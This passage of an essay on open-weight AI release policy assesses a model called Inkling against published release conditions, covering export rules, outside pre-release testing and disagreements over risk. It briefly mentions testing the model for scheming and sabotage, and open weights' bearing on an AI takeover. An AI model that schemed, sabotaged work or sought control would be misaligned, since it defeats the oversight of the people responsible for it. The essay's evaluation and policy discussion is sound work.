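American export rules have also long treated published material more leniently, which is why Gilmore thought he could send Merkle's paper abroad in 1989. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The US government announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Exempting published material makes sense for a research paper that anyone can read in a library, but exempting published weights can reward a developer for making the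 more dangerous choice. Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to sell a model to one foreign customer but could have given it to everyone without one.

### Would Inkling pass?

The written policies share several conditions. Developers should test a model as an attacker would use it, compare it with what is already available, reduce the dangers they find, and let someone other than the model's builders examine the evidence. Thinking Machines and the Centre for Future Generations also want the rest of society to prepare. The table applies these conditions to Inkling and adds a rule for stopping, which Thinking Machines considers necessary.

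| Condition | Evidence for Inkling | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as an attacker would use it | The company fine-tuned it to bring out its worst abilities | Yes |
| Compare it with models already public | Internal results were in line with other open-weight models | Yes |
| Let outsiders examine it | Four organisations tested it before release | Yes for the testing, no for the decision |
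| Reduce dangerous abilities | The company considers removing specialist knowledge an open research question | Not established |
| Make sure society is ready | The decision rested mainly on how much risk Inkling added | Largely untested |
| Say in advance what would stop a release | The company plans to publish such rules later | No |

The testing was fairly thorough. Thinking Machines tested Inkling and its smaller version, Inkling-Small, for knowledge of weapons and hacking and for the ability to apply it in realistic settings. It also tried harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI checked whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research checked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users,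 including people at risk of suicide.

The company also recognised that a model could add danger by being easier to use than its rivals, even if it was no more capable. It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound or its ease of customisation might have this effect. By contrast, DeepSeek's L1 tier, at least as the press describes it, depends only on capability.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. If its tests were accurate, this is a good reason to publish. Criminals would gain little, and honest users would gain another model that nobody can switch off. The weak answers about society's readiness matter less here, because withholding Inkling would have given defenders little extra time.

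The Centre for Future Generations might still object that a model can be no worse than others, such as GLM-5.2, without having been shown to be safe. Requiring proof of safety from Inkling alone would have protected few people. The requirement would do more good if it applied to every developer from a fixed date, including the first to release its weights.

Greenblatt's argument raises another disagreement that testing cannot settle. Two people can trust the same test results and still disagree about a model that adds some danger from weapons. Someone who thinks open weights make an AI takeover less likely may accept it, while someone who mainly fears pandemics will not. People who fear concentrated power may accept more risk than those who trust a few companies to behave well.

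Z.ai could not have relied on Inkling's main defence to justify releasing GLM-5.3, because the model was much better at building exploits than earlier open-weight models. DeepSeek's policy would have required at least an analysis of the red lines and the committee's approval for such a model. Thinking Machines would have had to answer its second question, whether defenders were ready, and it has not yet decided how to measure that.
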